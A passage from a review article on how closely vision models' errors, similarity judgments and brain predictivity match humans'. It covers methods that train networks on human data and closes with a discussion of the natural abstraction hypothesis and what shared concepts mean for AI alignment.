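The researchers' explanation is that the eye and the early stages of vision pass on mostly coarse detail during a 200-millisecond glimpse. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to contrast raised the score to 0.365, almost as much as the best blur did. Blurring raised the score in nearly all the models they tested, although too much blur lowered it again. A filter they optimised directly for error consistency scored 0.38, but they fitted and tested it on the same pictures.

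Blurring the images closed more than half of the gap with people without changing anything the network had learned. Much of the difference in errors therefore came from detail that the model could see but people could not in a brief glimpse, rather than from different concepts. The rest of the gap could still come from different representations.

### Mild and severe distortions

Average scores also combine pictures that people find easy with pictures they can barely recognise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped 14 kinds of distortion from the 2021 benchmark by their effect on people. For each condition, they converted human accuracies *a* to log-odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), and calculated

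difficulty = (mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

The conditions fell into four groups: those with hardly any effect, mild distortion, severe distortion, and distortion so extreme that people were guessing. The researchers left out the last group because shared errors mean little when people are guessing.

They tested 31 models, none of them a closed frontier system, and added a measure called misclassification agreement. It measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer on the pictures they both miss, corrected for chance. If a person and a model both fail to recognise a bear, error consistency counts this as agreement whatever they answered. Misclassification agreement counts it only if both gave the same wrong answer, such as "dog".

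Under mild distortion, convolutional networks and models trained on images with text ranked above vision transformers in error consistency with humans, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers overtook the convolutional networks, whose error consistency fell almost to zero with heavy blur or noise. Models trained with text still ranked high. No model came close to human levels overall.

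The transformers' low rank under mild distortion seems to show greater accuracy with less humanlike errors, but part of it may come from how the scores were calculated. Xu and colleagues divided each model's scores by the agreement between people, which corrects for how hard the pictures are but not for a difference in accuracy between model and person.

This problem affects misclassification agreement less because the measure ignores pictures that only one observer misses. Under mild distortion, several models approached the human level on this measure. When they failed on the same pictures as people, they often gave similar wrong answers. However, a very accurate model leaves few shared errors to compare.

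### Frontier systems on silhouettes

The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi is the main evidence on closed frontier models, commercial systems whose weights are not public. It tested 45 models, 23 of them closed. Each model chose one of 16 names for each of 80 filled silhouettes, and the researchers compared its errors with published answers from ten people. The four models that exceeded the people's average accuracy and also matched the error consistency between people were all closed systems, listed in the table as Claude Opus 4.6 and the last three versions of GPT.

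| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| CLIP (small version) | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP, also trained on images with text | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.431 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| GPT-5 | 78.5% | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
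| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |

On silhouettes, accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38 across all 45 models. Among the 34 models above human accuracy, the published scores had a correlation of only about 0.06. Error consistency therefore levels off once models surpass human accuracy, with no sign of a general decline.

Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy leaves error consistency free to vary, because κ can be rewritten as

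κ = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement)

where the covariance is between the model's result on each picture and the share of people who got that picture right. But the covariance has to shrink to zero as a model's errors disappear, so accuracy does limit κ. The limit just isn't tight here. A model at 85% accuracy could reach about 0.62 against a person at 72%, and most of the models scored well below that.

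Among models above human accuracy, the closed systems average about 0.44 and the others about 0.35, although the closed systems are slightly more accurate. The closed systems have moved closer to people as a group, so the four models are not isolated exceptions. However, the groups answered in different ways. Closed systems chose a name from a list in the prompt, while the researchers built a simple classifier on top of the models that only process images. The small CLIP model also scored higher than the average closed system, so a model does not need frontier scale to score this high.

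The evidence that these four models have reached human levels is weak. An interval about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures would be more than 0.4 wide with 80, though somewhat narrower here because the comparison averages over ten people. Among the closed systems above human accuracy, the standard deviation of the scores is only about 0.07, which sampling error could produce even if all of them were equally humanlike. For all of the four except GPT-5.4 Pro, the confidence interval around accuracy also includes the human average, so those three may not outperform people at all.

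Scores for pairs of human observers also varied, from 0.150 to 0.812, and the most typical person scored 0.616 against the other nine. Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore within the human range, but later versions of Opus scored much lower at similar or higher accuracy. If the differences are real, they come from something other than accuracy, such as a change in training.

Silhouettes are also a favourable test. In the 2020 comparison, they were the only images on which more accurate models made errors more like people's. In 2021, they were one of five sets with this pattern. A high score on silhouettes does not show that frontier systems have closed the gap on the twelve sets where it persisted.

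### A comparison at equal accuracy

On one task, frontier systems look like a modest improvement on older models of similar accuracy, but the margin of error is large. To find out whether they break the trend, researchers should test successive generations of them, alongside older models, on all 17 sets of pictures from 2021. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%.

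They also suggest choosing pictures that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the share of people's results that a model copies, whatever the model's accuracy. This makes scores easier to interpret but does not remove the ceiling. A model with 95% accuracy could copy at most 10% of people's results on these pictures, so its κ could not exceed 0.10.

Researchers therefore also need to compare models at similar accuracy. They could give every model the same blurred pictures, to approximate what people take in at a glance, and compare old and new models at difficulty levels where their accuracies match. They should report each score beside the highest possible score and include misclassification agreement. They should leave out models trained to imitate human judgments, since those models' scores would reflect that training.

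If newer models shared more errors with people than equally accurate older models did, across most kinds of picture, greater capability would be making recognition more humanlike, and the low scores of very accurate models would be mostly due to the ceiling effect. If they did so only on silhouettes, the four high scores would provide little evidence about frontier systems in general.

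## Whether accuracy and humanlikeness can be raised together

Several groups have tested whether high accuracy itself makes networks less humanlike by giving networks human data or a different training objective. Some of the resulting networks became much more humanlike on the chosen measure without becoming less accurate, so high accuracy does not force networks to diverge from people. But ordinary training for accuracy had not produced these gains.

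### How the neural harmonizer works

Fel and colleagues designed the neural harmonizer to remove the trade-off they had found between ImageNet accuracy and feature agreement. It trains a network both to name the object and to rely on the parts of the image that people marked in the ClickMe game.

For each training image that has a human map, the method first computes the network's gradient map. It then makes a series of copies of both maps, each one blurrier and smaller than the last. At every size it standardises the two maps by subtracting the map's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This step is necessary because gradients and human clicks have different units. It then sets all negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance. The remaining difference between the two maps, added up over all sizes, becomes part of the loss, the quantity that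 training reduces:

loss = λ₁ × Σᵢ ‖ *z*(*Pᵢ*(*M*))⁺ − *z*(*Pᵢ*(*H*))⁺ ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ × Σ *θⱼ*²

*M* is the network's map and *H* the human one. *Pᵢ* shrinks a map to size *i*, *z* standardises it, the plus sign means only positive values are kept, and the double bars denote the distance between the two results. The classification loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The last term penalises large weights *θ*, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the added terms count.

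Suppose an image is four pixels wide, with a hare's head in the first pixel and grass in the second. People mark only the head, so the human map is (8, 0, 0, 0), while the network's map is (1, 3, 0, 0). After standardising and removing negatives, these become (1.73, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1.63, 0, 0), which are 2.38 apart. If the network shifts its reliance to the head, giving a map of (3, 1, 0, 0), the distance falls to 0.10. At half the resolution, the head and grass merge into one pixel, and the network's original map already matches the human one. The fine comparison therefore corrects small errors of position that the coarse one allows.

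ClickMe covers only some of ImageNet's training images. For the others, the network learns from the classification loss alone.

### What harmonizing changed

Fel and colleagues trained a VGG16, a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer this way. All four moved beyond the Pareto front of the ordinary networks. The transformer improved the most, with its feature agreement more than doubling to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy improving by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 showed similar improvements, while EfficientNet-B0 improved a lot in agreement but hardly at all in accuracy.

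The rise in accuracy may not come entirely from the human maps. The researchers used their own training recipe and checked that, without the harmonizer, it reproduced the published accuracy of VGG16 and ResNet-50. They describe no such check for the transformer, so part of its 4% gain could come from the recipe. It matters more for the dispute that agreement rose so much without any loss of accuracy.

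Feature agreement is also a lenient test, because it compares the same kinds of gradient and human maps that the loss used, although on new images. The experiment with partly hidden animals is more independent, because the loss did not directly train the networks to decide from a fragment of an object. Even so, the harmonized networks, especially the transformer, matched people's accuracy curves better than the trade-off among ordinary networks would predict.

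In their 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues also tested whether harmonizing networks helps them predict IT responses. They harmonized six networks, including a ConvNeXt and two designs that combine convolution with attention, and compared them with the 135 ordinary networks they had tested on the spatially mapped recordings. The harmonized networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network in both IT regions of one monkey and the single region recorded in the other, but they still explained only 50–60% of the variance.

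Linsley and colleagues conclude that the training of current networks is a bigger obstacle than their architecture. The experiment supports this, since it used standard architectures. But the recordings came from face-responsive parts of IT, and ClickMe players nearly always painted animals' faces. Training on their maps teaches a network to rely on faces, so it should help with these neurons in particular. Testing harmonized networks on the Brain-Score recordings would show whether the benefit extends to IT in general.

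Neither study settles what happens at the highest accuracies. Fel and colleagues did not harmonize CLIP because training it is expensive, and they suspect such a model might need more human maps than ClickMe provides.

### A teacher for human similarity judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used human judgments of similarity instead of importance maps. The 4.7 million odd-one-out choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 images, too few to retrain a large network directly. The researchers therefore built a "teacher" model that imitates human judgments and used it to label as many new image triplets as they needed.

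The teacher was a version of SigLIP with a linear transformation fitted to human choices, as in the researchers' earlier work. This time they fitted it to estimates of how likely people were to make each choice, which preserves information about how close the choices were. They also kept the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, so that images near each other in the original network stayed near each other. The teacher's odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

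Next, they ran ImageNet's training images through the teacher and grouped them into 500 clusters by similarity. From these they drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher gave a probability that each of the three pairs was the most similar. They call this dataset AligNet.

Finally, they trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce those probabilities:

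loss = Σₖ *pₖ* log(*pₖ* / *qₖ*) + λ × ‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

Here *pₖ* is the teacher's probability for pair *k* and *qₖ* is the student's. The second term penalises large changes in the student's weights *θ* from their starting values *θ*₀, which helps preserve what the student has already learned.

Suppose the teacher gives lizard and dog a probability of 0.7, lizard and leaf 0.2, and leaf and dog 0.1. A student that swaps the first two probabilities has a mismatch of 0.63. A student that picks the right pair but gives it 0.98, with 0.01 for each of the others, has a mismatch of 0.59. In this case, the loss penalises overconfidence almost as much as a wrong choice. This may explain why the students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times rose from between roughly 0 and 0.18 to about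 0.5.

### How much the human judgments contributed

All the students agreed with people more often after training, and the largest gains were on coarse triplets. To find out how much of the improvement came from human data, Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students with a teacher not fitted to human choices. The table shows agreement with the majority choice on coarse triplets.

| Student | Before | Ordinary teacher | Human-aligned teacher |
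|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S classifier | 40.1% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L classifier | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP (base size) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

About 20 of the 32 points gained by the ViT-B classifier came from copying the similarities of a stronger model, SigLIP, without any human judgments. DINOv2, which began with the highest agreement, got worse with ordinary SigLIP as its teacher and improved only with the human-aligned version. Human data therefore mattered most for the students that had the least to learn from ordinary SigLIP.

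The three classifiers differ in size but learned from the same images. Before the extra training, the smallest agreed with people most often, as we would expect if more accurate models became less humanlike. Afterwards the order was reversed. If the larger networks had lost the information needed for humanlike judgments, training on ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures might have restored it, but they would have had no obvious advantage over the smallest. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that extra capacity makes it easier to add the broad structure of human concepts to what a network already represents.

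The training also made the students more alike. Networks with different objectives represented images quite differently before it and much more similarly afterwards. In this case they converged towards people, because the teacher supplied a human target.

### Effects on recognition

Muttenthaler and colleagues then froze the students and trained simple classifiers on their representations. In the hardest test, with only one labelled training image per category, performance improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier, also rose for all the students, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

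Another set of tests, called BREEDS, measures whether a classifier can recognise new members of a category it has learned. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every student improved. The order of the three ViT classifiers again reversed, with the largest going from worst to best.

Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points across ImageNet and its variants. After the training, the base-size SigLIP reached 82.8% on the standard ImageNet test, and its judgments on coarse triplets matched people's as often as those of any other student model. A single network can therefore have both high accuracy and humanlike similarity judgments.

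It is less clear that human judgments caused the gains in recognition. With one labelled image per category, students of the human-aligned teacher did only slightly, though significantly, better than students of the ordinary teacher. Much of the improvement in that test probably came from learning from SigLIP, a strong model. BREEDS provides better evidence that human judgments helped, because even the teacher's own network improved when trained on AligNet.

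Training on human similarity structure alone is also no substitute for ordinary training. A vision transformer trained from random weights on only AligNet did almost as well as the other students on THINGS and on some of the BREEDS tests. But with one labelled image per category, it reached only about 27% on ImageNet, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

### Training on brain recordings

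Gokce and colleagues tried to raise brain predictivity directly. They began with a trained network and fitted linear readouts from its layers to recorded brain responses. They then froze the readouts and adjusted the network itself, alternating between batches of brain data and batches of ImageNet photographs:

total loss = λ₁ × classification loss + λ₂ × squared error in predicted brain responses

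Freezing the readouts means that any improvement must come from the network's representations. The researchers trained the network this way separately on each of six datasets from macaques and people, then tested each resulting network on all eight of their datasets.

The gains were steady but modest. In a small vision transformer, average brain predictivity rose from 0.529 to 0.535 while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The largest gain was in a large transformer, from 0.539 to 0.547. Predictivity generally improved with more brain data and showed no sign of levelling off at current dataset sizes. The exception was one noisy EEG dataset, which made predictions slightly worse. Recordings from later visual areas helped more than those from early ones. A ConvNeXt and a ResNet-50 benefited little and got worse on some datasets.

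Accuracy fell with all six training datasets and in all five networks. This is the clearest case of a trade-off in these intervention studies, but it does not show that brainlike representations are bad for recognition. The researchers adjusted networks already trained for accuracy, so almost any second objective could have lowered it. A fairer test would include the brain data from the start of training, as the harmonizer does with human maps.

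Training on one dataset usually raised scores on the others too, by up to 0.01 or 0.02. A control that paired images with the wrong recordings confirmed that the networks were learning from the real responses. Some of this transfer is less impressive because the fMRI, MEG and EEG datasets built on THINGS share a pool of object photographs, so training on one and testing on another changes the people and the recording method more than the pictures. Better evidence is that training on a separate fMRI dataset of natural scenes improved the prediction of EEG responses to THINGS objects.

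### Mixing two training objectives

Humanlikeness can also improve without human data in training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compared two training objectives. Discriminative training, as in ordinary classification, teaches a network which label goes with an image. Generative training teaches it which images are probable, so it must represent more about an image than its category.

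Earlier comparisons of these objectives used networks that also differed in design, size and data. This study used one kind of network for both. If *s*ₖ is the network's score for category *k*, then

*P*(label *k* given image) = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

log *P*(image) = log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) − constant

The first line is how a classifier normally turns scores into probabilities. The second uses the overall size of the scores to measure how probable the image is. The constant is impossible to compute for real images, so during training the researchers draw artificial images from the network, then lower the probability of those images and raise that of real ones. The network learns to maximise

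α × *r* × log *P*(image) + (1 − α) × log *P*(label given image)

where *r* rescales the generative term so that both terms affect the weights about equally. With α at 0 the training is purely discriminative, and with α at 1 it is purely generative.

The researchers trained 11 networks across this range and tested them on six kinds of human data:

- judgments of distorted image patches
- judgments of how glossy a surface looks
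- the spread of people's answers to ambiguous photographs
- errors on altered pictures
- preference for an object's shape over its texture
- ClickMe maps

On all six, the network most like people had an intermediate α, often around 0.5.

The consistency is less striking than it seems, because nine of the 11 values of α are intermediate. If the scores were pure noise, an intermediate network would still be best on all six tests about 30% of the time. Purely generative training also uses no labels, which puts it at a disadvantage on tests of recognition. The comparison with purely discriminative training is more informative. The mixed networks did at least as well as discriminative ones on distorted patches, and better on gloss, human uncertainty and shape preference. The best values also cluster near the middle, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation.

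The study is good evidence that training on ordinary classification does not produce the most humanlike network for a given architecture and dataset. The researchers trained separate families of networks on ImageNet, small photographs and synthetic surfaces, so the study does not identify one network that is best at everything. Its findings also do not extend to the most accurate models. The researchers had to use compressed versions of the ImageNet images to make training practical.

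One of its results suggests that networks can show some humanlike behaviour without retraining. When the researchers altered a test image step by step to make it more probable according to the network, the network relied more on shape. Blurring test images also made CLIP's errors more humanlike without changing CLIP.

### Steering the geometry of representations

Kostousov and colleagues also did without brain data in training. Their penalty on how a ResNet-50 distributes its activity, which more than doubled reverse predictivity, has this form:

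loss = SimCLR loss + λ × |α − α*|

Here α is the rate at which the strengths of the activity patterns fall, and α* is its target. This α is unrelated to the mixing weight in the previous study. The researchers started with a target near 1, which other work had found in visual cortex, and also tried other targets.

The method raised reverse predictivity but lowered ordinary brain predictivity. Reverse predictivity rose mainly with α, while the loss of brain predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty, λ. Reaching the same α with a weaker penalty might therefore preserve more brain predictivity.

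The researchers also analyzed just the fifth of units that IT predicted best. In the networks with the highest α, IT explained 45% of the variance in these units, while the units explained 37% of the variance in IT. At intermediate values of α, each predicted the other about equally well. The change therefore made the network's most brainlike units easier to predict from IT, but not better at predicting IT.

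These results do not include recognition accuracy, and the training set had only 100 images per category, a fifth of which the researchers set aside for validation. The experiment shows that a training choice can change how well a network matches the brain, but it does not show that this is possible in a highly accurate network.

### Whether the gains carry over

A network trained to match one human measurement might remain unlike people in other ways. The harmonizer does best on this point, since training with human importance maps also improved networks' decisions about partly hidden animals and their prediction of IT neurons. Fel and colleagues had expected it to help with brain responses, perceptual similarity and visual reasoning. Gokce and colleagues cite evidence that training on brain data can also improve behaviour. Dapello and colleagues (2023) trained networks to match macaque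 IT and found that the networks behaved more like humans and were harder to fool with altered images.

The gains from AligNet carried over well to other judgments of meaning. On a dataset in which people had arranged images on a screen by similarity, the ViT-B classifier's correlation with people rose from 0.06 to 0.75. But when people rated pairs of images from a single category, the benefit was clear for animals and cars, while the human-aligned teacher had no apparent advantage over the alternatives for fruit, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because animals and vehicles are more common in THINGS. If so, the networks learned more about the objects in the human data than about how people judge similarity in general.

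AligNet hardly changed low-level perception. It moved scores by less than two points on BAPPS, the test with distorted patches on which better classifiers had become less humanlike. Most changes were improvements, but DINOv1 got significantly worse on one part of the test. On average, the students got better at recognizing objects in corrupted photographs and in drawings and sculptures, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse at both. SigLIP2, the strongest model to begin with, gained little or no accuracy on the unusual versions of ImageNet and lost accuracy on some.

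Training on more natural photographs does not clearly remove the need for such methods. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared four architectures trained on ImageNet with the same architectures trained on EcoSet, whose categories reflect what matters to people. The EcoSet networks agreed with people more often than the ImageNet networks in six of 12 comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets, and did much worse mainly on the boundaries between classes. The paper nevertheless describes them as less humanlike in most respects. For Inception-v3, agreement on coarse triplets was 45.9% with EcoSet and 36.1% with ImageNet, both far below the 66–69% that every student reached with the human-aligned teacher.

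## What the evidence implies for shared concepts in more capable systems

Networks can learn to judge similarity as people do when researchers train them on human judgments. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, expect more capable systems to acquire human concepts even without such training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The world favours certain concepts, because a short summary of most things contains nearly all the information that matters for predicting anything far away.
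2. Capable learners of many kinds find these summaries and use them.
3. People's everyday concepts are these same summaries.
4. More capable systems will therefore share people's concepts.

The three premises make up the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). One of his examples is a box of bouncing balls, a simple model of a gas. Small uncertainties about the balls' positions grow until nobody can predict the positions, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Any learner predicting the gas much later must rely on those quantities. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth applies the same reasoning to trees. The exact position of each cell in a tree has no predictable effect at a distance, so the concept "tree" leaves it out and includes what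 we can learn about other trees from one.

Wentworth's hopes for alignment depend heavily on the hypothesis. In the 2020 essay, he gave a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction would contain a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training on human feedback would produce a system that acts on that representation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he argued that if the hypothesis fails badly, a powerful system could not faithfully represent human instructions, and inspecting its internal activity would give only unreliable hints about its aims. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work directly on the hypothesis.

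### What the mathematics guarantees

The most exact version of the second premise is a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for everything the two observations have in common. For Alice's variable Λ, this means

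*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if she could also work it out from either observation alone:

*H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0

Here *H* is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observation. The theorem also holds approximately when this uncertainty is small.

Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two patches from a photograph of a bicycle that share only the bicycle's colour. Alice can tell the colour from either patch, so colour is a natural latent. Bob may describe the bicycle in different terms, but his hidden variable has to explain why the patches match, so it must determine the colour too. It need not include a scratch that appears in only one patch.

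Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of recovering her concept from Bob's, whatever hidden variable he uses, only if her concept is a natural latent. Bob could use either of the two raw patches as his hidden variable, so Alice's concept must be recoverable from each patch alone.

The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, whereas people and vision models often misname different pictures. Natural latents also do not exist for every pair of observations. Bob's variable determines Alice's concept, but extracting the concept might take an extremely long calculation, which Bob might never perform.

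### Three meanings of a shared concept

A system might share a concept with people in the weak sense that someone can read the information out of it. Wentworth points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, although nothing in the simulation picks out a tree. Neural networks often make this information easier to read out, with a single unit or a simple combination of units that responds to trees. Linear readouts test for information that is accessible in this way. They are the basis of brain predictivity, and they explain why a fitted transformation brought many networks much closer to human similarity judgments.

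A system shares a concept in a stronger sense if it uses the concept to make decisions. A network might contain a clear signal for "animal" but still identify a hare by the grass around it. Testing whether a network uses the signal requires an intervention, such as removing it from the network's activity and checking whether the answers change. The large comparisons of networks by accuracy do not include this test. Hiding parts of the image comes closest, but it only reveals which pixels a network depends on, which is not enough to identify the concept it uses.

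To share a concept in the strongest sense, a system must also organise its other knowledge around it as people do. People group lizards with dogs and fish because all are animals, and expect a newly discovered lizard to breathe and eat. The ViT-B classifier that placed lizards near plants had learned to name animals without grouping them this way. Odd-one-out tests on unmodified representations measure this kind of sharing most directly, especially when the images come from broadly different categories.

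*Asking without Telling* (2020) applied a similar distinction to language models. Researchers usually train a readout on categories they have chosen, which shows only that the model's activity contains information about those categories. This study instead let categories emerge from the representations and compared them with human ones. ELMo's categories picked out people, and BERT's picked out dates. A match with a human category is good evidence that the category is prominent in the model, but the method can miss categories that are present.

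For alignment, an overseer inspecting a system mainly needs its concepts to be readable. To follow an instruction sensibly in an unfamiliar situation, the system must also use the concepts in the instruction and extend them to new cases as people would.

### Where the evidence meets the premises

Comparisons of vision models provide little evidence about the first premise, which concerns the world rather than the learner. Wentworth proposed testing it by simulating a physical system in detail and measuring how much information about one part reaches distant parts. In the vision study closest to this question, Raugel and colleagues found that training on even satellite or microscope images made networks somewhat more brainlike. Very different scenes evidently share some useful visual structure.

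The evidence on the second premise is stronger, since networks with different designs tend to place the same images close together. But Shi and colleagues point out that two models can pass a weak test of agreement and fail a stronger one. For example, stretching all of one model's large distances while leaving the small ones alone would preserve every image's neighbours but change the overall pattern of similarities. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis requires agreement on all distances, but its main evidence concerns neighbours.

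The study of 162 vision models supports the third premise. Models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting monkeys' IT activity and people's choices, so some of what networks share with each other they also share with primates. The reason is less clear. The structure of the world may favour these dimensions, or the networks may have learned them from photographs that people took and labelled.

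The conclusion goes further than the three premises because it concerns what happens as capability grows. Most of the evidence on brain predictivity, similarity judgments and errors is relevant to this step, and it mostly shows that humanlikeness does not rise steadily among the most accurate models. All three premises could still be true. A stronger learner might keep the concepts people have and add others, which would fit the finding that IT activity predicts many of a network's units poorly.

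A stronger learner might also replace some human concepts with finer ones. Wentworth's explanation of why learners need abstractions allows for this. He argues that they summarise because they cannot pass around all the details, and he expects this limit to apply to real systems for the foreseeable future. But a system with more capacity could use longer summaries than people can. For some purposes, it might then stop using a person's concept of a tree and use a finer one, though the rougher human concept would still be easy to read out from the system.

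The experiments that trained networks on human data show that accurate networks can organise images much as people do. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such systems, but it is not evidence that the same organisation appears by default. If it did, the extra training would have made little difference.

### Capable models that are organised differently

If humanlike organisation were the only good way to represent the world, models without it would generalise badly. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this by comparing 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. It then measured how well the models could learn a new category from a handful of labelled examples (few-shot learning).

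Their theory treats learning as a conversation between a teacher and a student. The teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the table?" If the student's own representation gives the opposite answer to a share *ε* of such questions, the number of answers the student needs is proportional to

1 / (1 + *ε* log₂ *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log₂(1 − *ε*))

This factor is 1 when teacher and student never disagree, 1.9 when they disagree on 10% of questions, and 8.4 when they disagree on 30%. At 50%, the answers carry no information and the student cannot learn. Above 50%, learning gets easier again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them back. At 90%, the factor is again 1.9. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation between agreement and learning, with the worst learning at intermediate agreement.

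The researchers found such a relation on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The models that agreed most with people learned best from few examples, and those that agreed least still did better than those in the middle. Accuracy on unusual images had the same pattern:

| Five models with | Misleading natural photographs | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Black-and-white sketches |
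|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement with people | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Average agreement | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest agreement | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

Comparing groups of five models can exaggerate a pattern. Across all 491 models, after the researchers controlled for ImageNet accuracy, how far a model's agreement was from average, in either direction, correlated only weakly with its accuracy on these images (between 0.11 and 0.24). It better predicted how well the model learned from a single example, explaining about 20% of the variance.

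The theory may also be the wrong explanation for the models at the low end. A model whose similarities had nothing to do with people's would disagree on about half the questions, which is the worst case. Reversing a model's answers would help only if it disagreed on well over half. A simpler possibility is that categories are easy to separate in these models' representations, even though the distances between them are unlike those people perceive.

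BEiT, a family of vision transformers that learn by filling in missing parts of images, is the clearest example. All the BEiT models had very low agreement with people about how images should be arranged, but they had high few-shot scores, which means a simple classifier could learn new human categories from their activity with only a few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary.

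This weakens the case for the second premise, at least in its strongest form. The BEiT models learn well with unhumanlike representations, which suggests that capable learners have more than one good way to organise images. The U-shape also suggests that competition for better performance might not make every model more humanlike, because a family that does well with an unhumanlike representation could get worse if it became moderately more humanlike. This is speculative, since the study compared finished models and did not follow any model as it changed.

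### Steady convergence

Researchers who accept the whole argument expect models to keep becoming more humanlike as they improve. If they are right, vision models past human accuracy should predict brain responses increasingly well, approaching the noise ceiling, and their similarity judgments should move closer to people's. Their remaining mistakes should increasingly be ones that people also make, as far as the difference in accuracy allows.

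Some results support the view that vision models steadily converge on human concepts as they become more capable. Larger versions of DINOv3 matched human brain scans slightly better than smaller ones, and a few frontier models reached human levels of error consistency on silhouettes. But the gains in DINOv3 shrank with each increase in size, and a model's ImageNet accuracy had almost no relation to how well it matched people's odd-one-out choices. Part of the plateau in brain predictivity comes from the readout fitted to brain data, which may hide further gains. This does not explain the odd-one-out result, because comparing similarity judgments requires no such readout.

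### Convergence up to human level, then departure

Another forecast comes from Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah is known for his research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Hubinger wrote the essay after long discussions with Olah but warned that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

On this account, very simple models such as linear regressions are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the necessary concepts and use muddled substitutes. More powerful networks have clearer concepts. Hubinger's example is InceptionV1, which Olah found easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Olah expected interpretability to keep improving until roughly human-level performance, after which concepts would remain clear but become "quite alien".

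The rise and fall that Linsley and colleagues report for IT predictivity does not have the timing expected if models had outgrown human concepts. In that case, the different measures should turn at about the same point, near human performance. Predictivity on the Brain-Score data peaked at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, and a model at that level would be well below human accuracy even with several correct labels allowed per image. Agreement with people about distorted image patches peaked even earlier.

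How well a model predicts brain activity is also an indirect test of whether its concepts are clear. Colin and colleagues tested clarity more directly, but they studied six networks, which is too few to establish whether clarity changes with accuracy.

Volunteers would fail to name either a clear but alien concept or a muddled one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. An alien concept that captured something useful about the world should recur across many models, unlike a muddle peculiar to one network. So one way to distinguish them is to look for dimensions that many models share but people cannot interpret. In the study of 162 vision models, volunteers could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared dimensions. There is therefore little sign that current vision models share many alien concepts, although the study could have missed rare or subtle ones.

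Hubinger himself doubted the last part of the curve. He suggested that concepts might seem alien only because people are inspecting them unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might continue to understand them. If so, a system could have concepts that people lack but could still come to understand.

### Agreement where circumstances overlap

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea of a single best representation. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red. On this view, a bee's representation of a flower suits the bee's eyes, body, energy supply and needs, and is not a failed attempt at a human one. A network has an Umwelt too, which depends on its architecture, training data and objective.

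The hypothesis predicts that some systems share some representations because they developed under similar constraints. Bosch and colleagues argue that current vision models resemble people because engineers have given them a very human environment. The models learn from photographs people took, often with categories people named, and their designs use ideas from the human visual system.
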